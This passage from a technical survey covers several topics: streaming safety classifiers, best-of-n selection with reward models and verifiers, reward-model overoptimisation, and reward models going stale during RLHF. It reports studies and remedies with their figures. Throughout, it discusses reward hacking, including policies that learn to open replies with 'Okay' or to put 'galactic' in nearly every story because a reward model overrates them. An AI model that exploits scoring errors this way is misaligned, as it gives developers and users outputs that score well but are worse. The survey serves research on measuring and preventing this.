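Yu and colleagues also trained a version on complete answers only. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, it caught 61.3% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 88.7% after they added partial answers to the training data. A filter trained on complete answers can therefore be too slow to flag harm in partial ones, whereas Li and Sheng's classifiers were too quick to raise an alarm. Yu and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for this comparison, so the second filter may just flag more of everything. They argue that the gain is not a shift in threshold because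 it persists at later sentences, but a filter that flags more would also catch more harm at every stage.

In a later, less favourable test, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on each of five datasets, and Qwen3Guard-Stream had the higher streaming F1 on all of them. SentGuard trailed by 0.5 to 2.7 points on the three datasets where it ran at the ends of sentences, and by 6.0 and 9.8 points on the two where both filters ran every ten tokens. On those two, SentGuard had to judge fragments after being trained on whole sentences, which may explain much of the larger gap. These F1 scores also do not reflect how early a filter catches harm.

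### Leaving the training unchanged

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, argues for simply running a full-answer filter more often. The filter, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and reads the user's request, the answer and any image. It was trained on 123,093 public examples with ordinary safe-or-unsafe labels. It outputs a probability of harm in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning. Each pass takes about 68 milliseconds, which is fast enough to rerun the filter on the whole answer so far at the end of every sentence.

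ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished. The median interruption came 7% of the way through, and users would not have seen 87.7% of the harmful text. Na's explanation is that harmful answers are usually recognizable as harmful within the first sentence or two. The test therefore provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful late.

But ResponseGuard also interrupted 28.5% of safe answers. If those answers had ten sentences each and the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 3.3% per check would produce this figure. Na chose a threshold that favors early interception and notes that a product could give up some of this benefit to reduce false alarms. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 reduced the share of harmful answers interrupted only slightly, to 94.3%, but Na does not report how many safe answers were interrupted at the higher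 threshold. As it stands, the filter would be better suited to a product in which an alarm triggers a slower second check than to one in which an alarm ends the answer.

Fang and colleagues also avoid retraining, but they replace the filter's final verdict with signals from inside it. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They pick the features that respond more strongly to unsafe examples than to safe ones, and stop the answer when a weighted sum of those features crosses a threshold. The method needs labels only for complete examples.

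Their method averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best filter trained on token labels. Nearly all of the lead came from SafeRLHF, where their method scored 88.8 and the filter scored 63.7. On the other two sets, it scored 3.4 points lower and 0.2 points higher.

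## Reward models and verifiers used to pick the best of many samples

Best-of-n sampling avoids some of the problems above. The critic compares answers to one prompt, so the prompt offset cancels, and it scores only finished answers. But developers train and test critics on ordinary answers, while best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n answers.

Suppose the earlier critic, which overrates one answer in 1,000, always gives the top score to those answers, that they are all bad, and that it ranks the rest perfectly. Its accuracy on random pairs will be 99.8%, because only about 0.2% of the pairs contain a bad answer and a normal one. A test set of 300 pairs will more likely than not contain no such pair. But best-of-n returns a bad answer with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

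Suppose normal answers have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad answers have a quality of −3.

| Samples (n) | Chance of returning a bad answer | Average quality of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

At first, more samples help because most draws contain no bad answer and the critic picks the truly best one. By n = 1,000, the returned answer is on average worse than one picked at random.

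Overscoring a bad answer hurts best-of-n much more than underscoring a good one. If the critic instead gave one excellent answer in 1,000 the lowest score, its test accuracy would again be 99.8%, but best-of-n would do almost as well, because it would return the next-best answer. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the overscoring problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

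### The rise and fall in experiments

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution's final answer was right. With 6-billion-parameter models, the share of test problems solved rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then began to fall. The team attributes the fall to solutions that fool the verifier, which a larger search eventually finds.

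Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. They infer that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly, which could explain why it was possible to fool it. Some of its training labels were also misleading, since a solution with faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer.

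Measuring the fall precisely requires a huge number of trusted judgements, which are expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a model in place of the people:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, served as the gold reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the better one in each of 100,000 pairs.
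3. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

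best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly errors in the proxy erode it. Their values differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of later tests with up to 60,000 samples.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, with a gain of 1. At 10,000 samples the gain is still 0.81. The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so a developer who moderately overshoots the best n loses little. The fall in the table above is much steeper because the bad answers there are very bad and are always picked when they are sampled.

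Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fit the results for proxies of every size, and only *b* changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

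Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Because the gold model replaced human judges, the experiment doesn't measure the gold model's errors. A proxy trained on real human preferences could diverge from what people want in ways this design can't reveal.

The fall does not show up in the proxy reward, because picking the highest-scoring sample raises that reward automatically. If an image reward model gave pictures random scores with a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of 100 would still raise the average score by 2.5. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of a better picture when the same reward model was used to choose and grade it, as in some of the image searches described earlier.

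### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Random noise in the scores is not enough to explain a fall. Suppose a score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The winner among 1,000 answers will then score about 4.6 above average, and its quality will be about 2.3 above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but quality keeps rising with n. Gao and colleagues give the general formula:

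gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

Since their gold reward fell, they conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that another kind of error is involved.

One possibility is that the errors are heavy-tailed. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so very large ones are rare enough that an answer usually needs some real quality to get an extremely high score. When errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are common enough to account for nearly all of the highest scores. As n grows, the winner is then increasingly likely to have a huge error, and its expected quality drops back towards the average.

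Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not solve this problem. For example, suppose errors are so heavy-tailed that the chance of a score above t is 1/t². The reference policy writes an answer scoring above a million once in a trillion tries. A new policy that writes such answers once in 1,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score at least 1,000 higher. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02. True quality has hardly changed, since 99.9% of its answers come from the same distribution as before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2.

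Best-of-n can't make this jump. It returns an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was. The new policy in the example makes the freak answers a billion times as likely.

Heavy-tailed errors can't fully explain why performance fell in experiments. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so its errors can't exceed 1, yet its benefit still peaked and then fell. A critic with bounded errors can do harm if those errors are concentrated among the answers it scores highest.

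### How large the loss can be

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much true reward can be lost because of a critic's average error. They define ε² as the mean squared difference between the critic's score and the true reward over answers sampled from the reference policy. Ordinary training reduces this kind of error.

Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the answers it returns is at most n × ε², and the typical error can be as large as √(n × ε²). Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the critic is exact except that it gives a worthless answer the top score once in 1,000 samples. Then ε² is 0.001, and the limit on the typical error is 0.1 for n = 10 and 1 for n = 1,000. The actual average overestimate is well below the limit for n = 10, at 0.01, but reaches 0.63 for n = 1,000. Huang and colleagues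 construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate, so no proof could give best-of-n a much better guarantee from ε² alone.

Too few samples are also a problem, because there may be no good answer among them. The number needed depends on coverage, a measure of how readily the reference policy produces the answers we want. To calculate it, we divide the ideal policy's probability of an answer by the reference policy's, and average this ratio over the ideal policy's answers. If one in 50 of the reference policy's solutions is correct, and the ideal policy writes only the correct ones, in the same relative proportions, the average is 50. A larger average means worse coverage, and the number of samples, n, must be at least about as large as the average.

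In best-of-n, n controls both the search for good answers and the exposure to the critic's errors. With the best choice of n, the guaranteed loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, while the best possible algorithm achieves a loss proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, before accounting for constants and coverage. The disadvantage disappears if the ratio of probabilities is never much above its average, as in the example of the correct solutions, where every ratio is 50. A well-tuned best-of-n may therefore be hard to beat on tasks with simple right or wrong answers.

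### What the amount of training data implies for n

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* how far a policy should be optimised given the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their simplified model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. The gain over the reference policy has two upper bounds.

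The first comes from the KL budget K. With normal rewards, a policy within this budget can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The second comes from the M comparisons in the training data. These involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others. So the policy can't do better on average than the best of 2M random responses, and the expected gain from that is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). Together the two ceilings give

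gain ∝ √min(log M, K).

A suitable set of comparisons can provably reach this up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels. Under this law, more data should help little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all proxy sizes, the √(log M) curve explained 97.0–99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 94.7–96.3% with noisy ones.

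The results clearly show that returns diminish steeply, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula and for the theory's explanation of the gain. A curve in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The theory attributes the gain to choosing among responses that appeared in the comparisons, but the experiment used new prompts and responses, so the proxies had to generalise.

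On an optimistic reading of the law, the largest useful n grows in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, and increasing it helps only until it reaches the ceiling set by the data, roughly log(2M). A more cautious estimate is that n should grow in proportion to √M, because Aouad and colleagues guarantee a good ranking by comparing every pair within one set of responses, and M comparisons are enough for a set of only about √(2M). A team that collects ten times as many comparisons can therefore justify between about 3 and 10 times as many samples.

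The formulas can't determine n itself. With 300,000 comparisons, they give about 2,100 samples on the cautious basis and 1.6 million on the optimistic one, and both figures assume that every comparison is relevant to the prompt. A developer would do better to measure where the peak is and use the law only to predict how the peak shifts as the data grow.

The law also predicts that the gain levels off, but in experiments it often falls. The proxy in the theory is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data. For a response unlike anything in the data, that estimate is the average reward, so the response is never picked because of a score that is high by chance. A real reward model gives such a response an arbitrary score, which may be high. Many of the proposed remedies try to keep unfamiliar responses from being picked for this reason.

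### Remedies that limit how the score is used

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing the number of samples, n, when the expected true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, this reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses this result to find the peak from a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and calculates the n at which the expected gold reward stops rising.

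The same algorithm can tune softer forms of selection. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If four responses score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, ordinary best-of-n always returns the fourth, while soft best-of-n with λ = 5 returns it 86% of the time and the third 12% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. If scores are uniformly distributed, the result is almost identical to the ideal KL-penalised policy.

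One synthetic test reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of responses. From about 50 samples onwards, tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. A more realistic test used small proxies trained on comparisons in which 25% of the labels were wrong. Tuning either n or λ avoided the decline in true reward, and when a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it. The main drawback is that HedgeTune needs gold scores for calibration, for example from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. A developer who has gold scores can also lower n, so soft selection is most useful where n is already fixed.

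The algorithm of Huang and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism, also selects at random but limits how much it can favour any answer. It works as follows:

1. Sample n answers and score them.
2. Find a cutoff c such that the average of max(0, score − c)/β over the answers is 1. This quantity is each answer's weight.
3. Go through the answers in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

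For the four scores above and β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the algorithm returns the highest-scoring response about 75% of the time and the second-highest about 25%.

The weights rise linearly instead of exponentially, so the algorithm can't make a rare answer enormously more likely. If scores run from 0 to 1, the average score is at least 0.1, and β = 0.1, no weight exceeds about 10. An overrated answer that makes up one sample in 1,000 will then be chosen only about 1% of the time, as in best-of-10. That chance stays at about 1% even with 10,000 samples, whereas best-of-10,000 is almost certain to choose the overrated answer. Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm achieves the best possible guarantee, with a loss proportional to ε, if β suits the critic's error and the policy's coverage. In practice neither is known exactly, so developers must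 tune β.

The experiments used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and up to 8,192 samples per problem. With OASST, the weakest of four reward models, ordinary best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%, which is not a clear difference. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n. The evidence is therefore good that InferenceTimePessimism prevents harm from a poor critic, but much weaker that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

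Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative, because it restrains all unusual answers, including good ones. They instead subtract a penalty from each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer is to the reward model. To measure this, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its squared error serves as the penalty. The system then returns the answer with the highest value of

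score − λ × prediction error.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter language model, the OASST reward model and up to n = 512 samples. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K problems, so the other two tasks in the table test how well the penalty transfers. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
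|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall on GSM8K and raised the peak. But on the two harder tasks, accuracy was highest when the system ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar answer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being unreliable on such problems. The penalty may also work partly by favouring the expected format. In one of their examples, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The method might therefore help less on open-ended questions, where a good answer can take many unfamiliar forms.

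Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor learned to predict the reward model's features, but never exceeded 74.9% when it learned to predict the output of a randomly initialised network. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but gave lower final accuracy, probably because they also predicted well on unfamiliar answers.

A developer can also detect doubtful scores with an ensemble, which means training several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and using their lowest or average score. If three models each overrate one in 1,000 answers, and their errors are independent, all three will overrate only one answer in a billion. But an ensemble offers no protection against a mistake that all its models learned from the same data. The subtitle of a study by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) is "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not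 eliminate reward hacking", which is what we would expect if models share some errors but not others. Taking the lowest score also brings back the prompt offset, since each model has its own, so the developer should first centre each model's scores within the prompt. Ensembles require more training, but each model still learns from the same data with the same loss.

### Remedies that change what the critic learns

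The methods above do not change how the critic ranks the best answers, but another approach is to improve that ranking. In best-of-64 sampling, the winner comes from the critic's top 10% of answers 99.9% of the time, so ranking mistakes among the other 90% hardly matter unless they push a bad answer into the top group.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make a similar argument for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the penalty's weight β is 0.1, 63% of the ideal policy's answers come from the top-scoring tenth. They calculate that a critic which ranks only the top 10% correctly can still bring the policy close to the best possible win rate. With a critic that reverses the order of the top answers, the policy does well at low KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

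Training a reward model on top answers is difficult because the policy rarely writes any. Answers from stronger models are easy to get, but the reward model may learn to recognise those models' style instead of the quality of their answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore use rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each prompt, then compares two strong answers and adds criteria that distinguish them. A smaller model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

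Refining the rubrics through four comparisons of diverse, strong answers raised their agreement with GPT-4.1's own preferences, with ties counted as errors. Agreement rose from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of better answers and from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weaker ones. The gain was larger on the better answers, which is where it matters according to the theory. A policy trained on medical questions with the refined rubrics beat a reference model in 34.4% of comparisons, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, which could inflate the gain, but the score on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

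Overoptimisation still occurred with the refined rubrics, only later in training. The study did not test best-of-n. The argument should also apply to best-of-n, which depends at least as heavily on the top answers, but the benefit could be larger or smaller.

The critics discussed so far score each answer on its own, although best-of-n always produces n answers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier on whole sets of candidates. The verifier takes as input the language model's internal states for all the final answers to a problem and predicts the probability that each is correct, so it can learn from patterns in the set, such as how many solutions agree and how similar their internal states are.

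Their verifier chose the right answer from 64 candidates on 58.7% of problems from AMC12, an American school mathematics competition. The best competing method, a PRM with 7 billion parameters, reached 55.2%. A version with the same architecture that saw only one candidate at a time predicted correctness no better than a simple classifier, so the benefit came from seeing the other candidates, not from a larger network. The verifier's confidence in the answer it selected was also more accurate than that of the competing verifiers, which matters because selected answers tend to have scores that are too high (the winner's curse).

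Simple voting uses some of the same information but can override a good critic. On one problem with 16 candidates, a single-answer classifier gave its highest score to the only correct solution. Weighted voting, which adds up the scores of matching answers, ranked that solution lower because no other candidate had the same answer. Voting also depends on recognising when two answers are equivalent. When Kim and colleagues replaced the program that checks equivalence with a coin flip, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 32.1% to 24.6% with weighted voting. With their verifier, which they had retrained to allow for the unreliable check, accuracy fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%.

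The method adds about 0.006 seconds for 16 candidates, compared with 130 seconds for a language model that reads and compares the full solutions. But it needs access to the policy's internal states, and its gains became clear only with about 16 or more candidates. All the tests were on mathematics. The training loss also gives every candidate equal weight, so it does not target errors among the highest scores. The largest test used 64 candidates, while the performance of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier peaked at 400, so it is unclear whether reading the candidates together prevents the later fall in performance or only delays it.

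## Fixed reward models used while the policy they judge keeps changing

A developer usually fits a reward model once, to people's choices between answers from an early policy. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. After enough updates, the reward model scores answers that the early policy almost never wrote, and training never checked its scores for them. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because the inputs change while the right score for each input stays the same.

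In reinforcement learning, changes to the policy accumulate because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and can make an answer at most n times as likely. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates answers that open with "Okay", and each update raises the odds of that opening by 5%. If the early policy opens one answer in 100,000 this way, the share after 200 updates is about 15%. Best-of-n would need nearly 15,000 samples to match that. A dataset of 10,000 pairs from the early policy would probably contain no such answer, so the reward model would not have learned how to score one from the preferences.

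In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% in 200 training steps. They trained another policy to write short stories, and it ended up using the word "galactic" in almost all of them, whatever the prompt.

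### Evidence that accuracy falls

Developers have long known about this problem. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, sampling the answers from better versions of its chat model as they became available. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that reward models go "stale" during training and that periodically training a new one is slow.

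*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models improved over many rounds in production. Its reward models correctly predicted about 55–60% of preferences in later batches of one kind of chat data and 50–55% in another. Random guessing would get 50% in both. Accuracy on a new batch rose once the developers added it to the training data, and accuracy on earlier batches held steady or improved slightly.

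Some of the low accuracy on later batches may come from harder pairs rather than staleness. As Llama 2's chat model improved, annotators much more often called two answers nearly equal or said they were unsure. But retraining doesn't make the pairs easier, so the recovery after retraining in *CharacterFlywheel* suggests that staleness caused part of the loss.

The same ambiguity affects a finding by Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *MetaRM*. At several points during PPO, they sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the reward model's scores for the two answers grew closer together. They conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart. But a policy's answers often become more alike during reinforcement learning, and even a perfect reward model would then give them closer scores.

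### Why more data from the old policy may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that even unlimited data from the early policy can produce the wrong reward model. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Such a model can only approximate them, and the best approximation depends on which answers are common.

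Suppose people like 200-word answers best and are indifferent between 100 and 300 words, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. The early policy writes 100 words 60% of the time, 200 words 30% of the time and 300 words 10% of the time. If pairs of answers are sampled from this policy, 36% contain a 100-word and a 200-word answer, and people choose the longer one. Only 6% contain a 200-word and a 300-word answer, and people choose the shorter one. The best fit therefore rewards length, and collecting more pairs from the same policy would not change that.

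Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer. Once the two percentages have swapped, so that the policy writes 300 words 60% of the time and 100 words 10% of the time, the best fit penalises length. A reward model that could represent a peak at 200 words would avoid the problem, given enough data, because the early pairs include answers of every length. The argument therefore assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. This is reasonable, since no real reward model can, but the argument doesn't show how large the error will be.

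Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift by reusing the old comparisons with different weights. They multiply the loss for each pair by

weight = (new policy's probability of y₁ × new policy's probability of y₂) / (old policy's probability of y₁ × old policy's probability of y₂).

In the example, the weight is 1/6 for pairs of 100- and 200-word answers, and 6 for pairs of 200- and 300-word answers. This changes the first group's share from 36% to 6% and the second's from 6% to 36%, the same shares as if the new policy had written the pairs. The method needs no new answers or labels, but it needs the old policy's probability for every answer, so it can't use preference data from unknown models.

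Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on pairs from the early policy.
2. Run PPO for 100,000 samples.
3. Retrain the reward model on the original pairs, with weights for the current policy.
4. Continue PPO with the new reward model, and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the early one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

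The first test of the correction used a toy problem with a known true reward and a reward model too small to represent it. Without the correction, the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's samples fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. With the correction, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

The language experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges to label the pairs and perform the final evaluation. On Reddit summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with PPO and 73.6% with three rounds of OCRM, averaged over three runs. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 64.9% with GRPO and 79.8% with OCRM. On chatbot tasks, the gains were only about 3 points. Three rounds of OCRM took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

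The ablations, from single runs of the 1-billion-parameter policy, suggest that much of the gain has another source:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value model | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the 12.1-point gain appeared when the team kept the original reward model and only moved the reference for the KL penalty.

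The weights in these experiments also differed very little. For a long answer, the ratio of probabilities is a product over many tokens, so a few pairs can get enormous weights and dominate the training. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The theory no longer guarantees the right fit with such flattened weights. Retraining might help even with equal weights, because a new reward model may not share all the accidental errors that the policy had learned to exploit. The ablations do not test that possibility. There is good evidence that the whole procedure beats ordinary PPO, but much weaker evidence of how much the reweighting contributes.

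### Collecting new comparisons each round

New labels provide information that reweighting cannot, because they cover answers missing from the old data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how far this helps. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human annotators, as Gao and colleagues did, and repeated the following process for four rounds:

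1. The latest policy, with 410 million parameters, writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair.
3. The team trains a new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters.
4. PPO optimises a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, including when the team trained the final proxy on only the latest 1,000 pairs. That proxy had the same amount of data as the first, so the improvement probably came from using a more recent policy's answers.

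Training on the pairs from all rounds worked even better. When the team sampled from all rounds but kept the total at 1,000 pairs, the result was only slightly better than with the latest pairs alone. Keeping old data therefore seems to help mainly because it makes the training set larger.

The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every setting tested. In every round, the proxy's scores drifted away from the gold scores again as the policy moved beyond the answers in the latest data, so a new reward model is up to date only at the start of the next round of optimisation.

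Wolf and colleagues got the best results by restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy. When they continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to reinforce. Averaging the weights of earlier and later policies helped in most runs, but the worst ones did not recover. A better reward model may therefore not repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged.

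OCRM, by contrast, always continues from the latest policy. In one longer run, its win rate was still rising slightly in the fifth round, from 74.4% to 74.9%. OCRM used a KL penalty weight of 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in the iterated study, so its policies may never have become overoptimised enough to need correction.

### Adapting without new labels

Several methods try to adapt the reward model to the policy's new answers without asking anyone to judge them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) sample ten answers to each prompt and group them by meaning. If one group is large enough, they label an answer from it as preferred and one from another group as rejected, then add the pair to the human preference data. Retraining the reward model and then the policy raised the win rate on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 instructions, from 46.8% to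 50.2%.

This method works if the policy's most common answer is usually its best, as it often is for factual questions. But if the policy already flatters the user in most of its answers, the labels may favour flattery. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons.

MetaRM adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for the policy's new answers. Before each training step on the original preferences, it temporarily changes the parameters to widen the gaps between those scores, then computes the preference gradient at the changed parameters and applies it to the original ones. Widening the gaps cannot establish which answer should rank higher. On helpfulness, human judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 44% of the time after one round, 69% after three and 65% after four. Dou and colleagues also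 found a late decline on harmlessness and summarisation, and conclude that the method has an upper limit. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so any single decline could be chance, but the share of answers GPT-4 preferred also fell in all three cases.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes another approach, called DIAL. One part of the reward model learns to tell labelled answers from unlabelled answers of the new kind. The rest learns to predict the known preferences while representing both kinds of answer so similarly that the first part can't tell them apart. The hope is that whatever made an answer good in the labelled data will then carry over to the new answers.

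DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese. When the labels were for short arguments and the test was on full student essays, the rank correlation with human grades rose from 0.508 to 0.556. Training on labelled essays gave 0.855, so most of the gap remained. Wu and Choudhury did not test DIAL on drift during reinforcement learning, which poses an extra difficulty. If the new answers differ from the old ones mainly in flattery, a representation that hides the difference may stop the reward model from rewarding flattery, but the model then can't penalise flattery either.

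Lee and colleagues avoid retraining a reward model by using a general language model as the judge. It rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives each number. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries in 60% of comparisons with summaries from a policy trained using a reward model, which had learned from the preferences of a judge of the same size. The general model never learned from the early policy's answers, so it can't go stale in the same way. But it is still fixed, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

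### Reading the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model direct information about how the policy is changing. For each answer, the reward model receives the policy's last-layer internal states along with the text. A small attention module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the answer and gradually gets more weight during training. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this module and the final scoring layer, which takes much less compute than retraining the whole reward model.

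The reward model's own scores determine the training pairs for these updates. In each group of answers to a prompt, the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A second loss term encourages one answer to stand out from the rest of its group.

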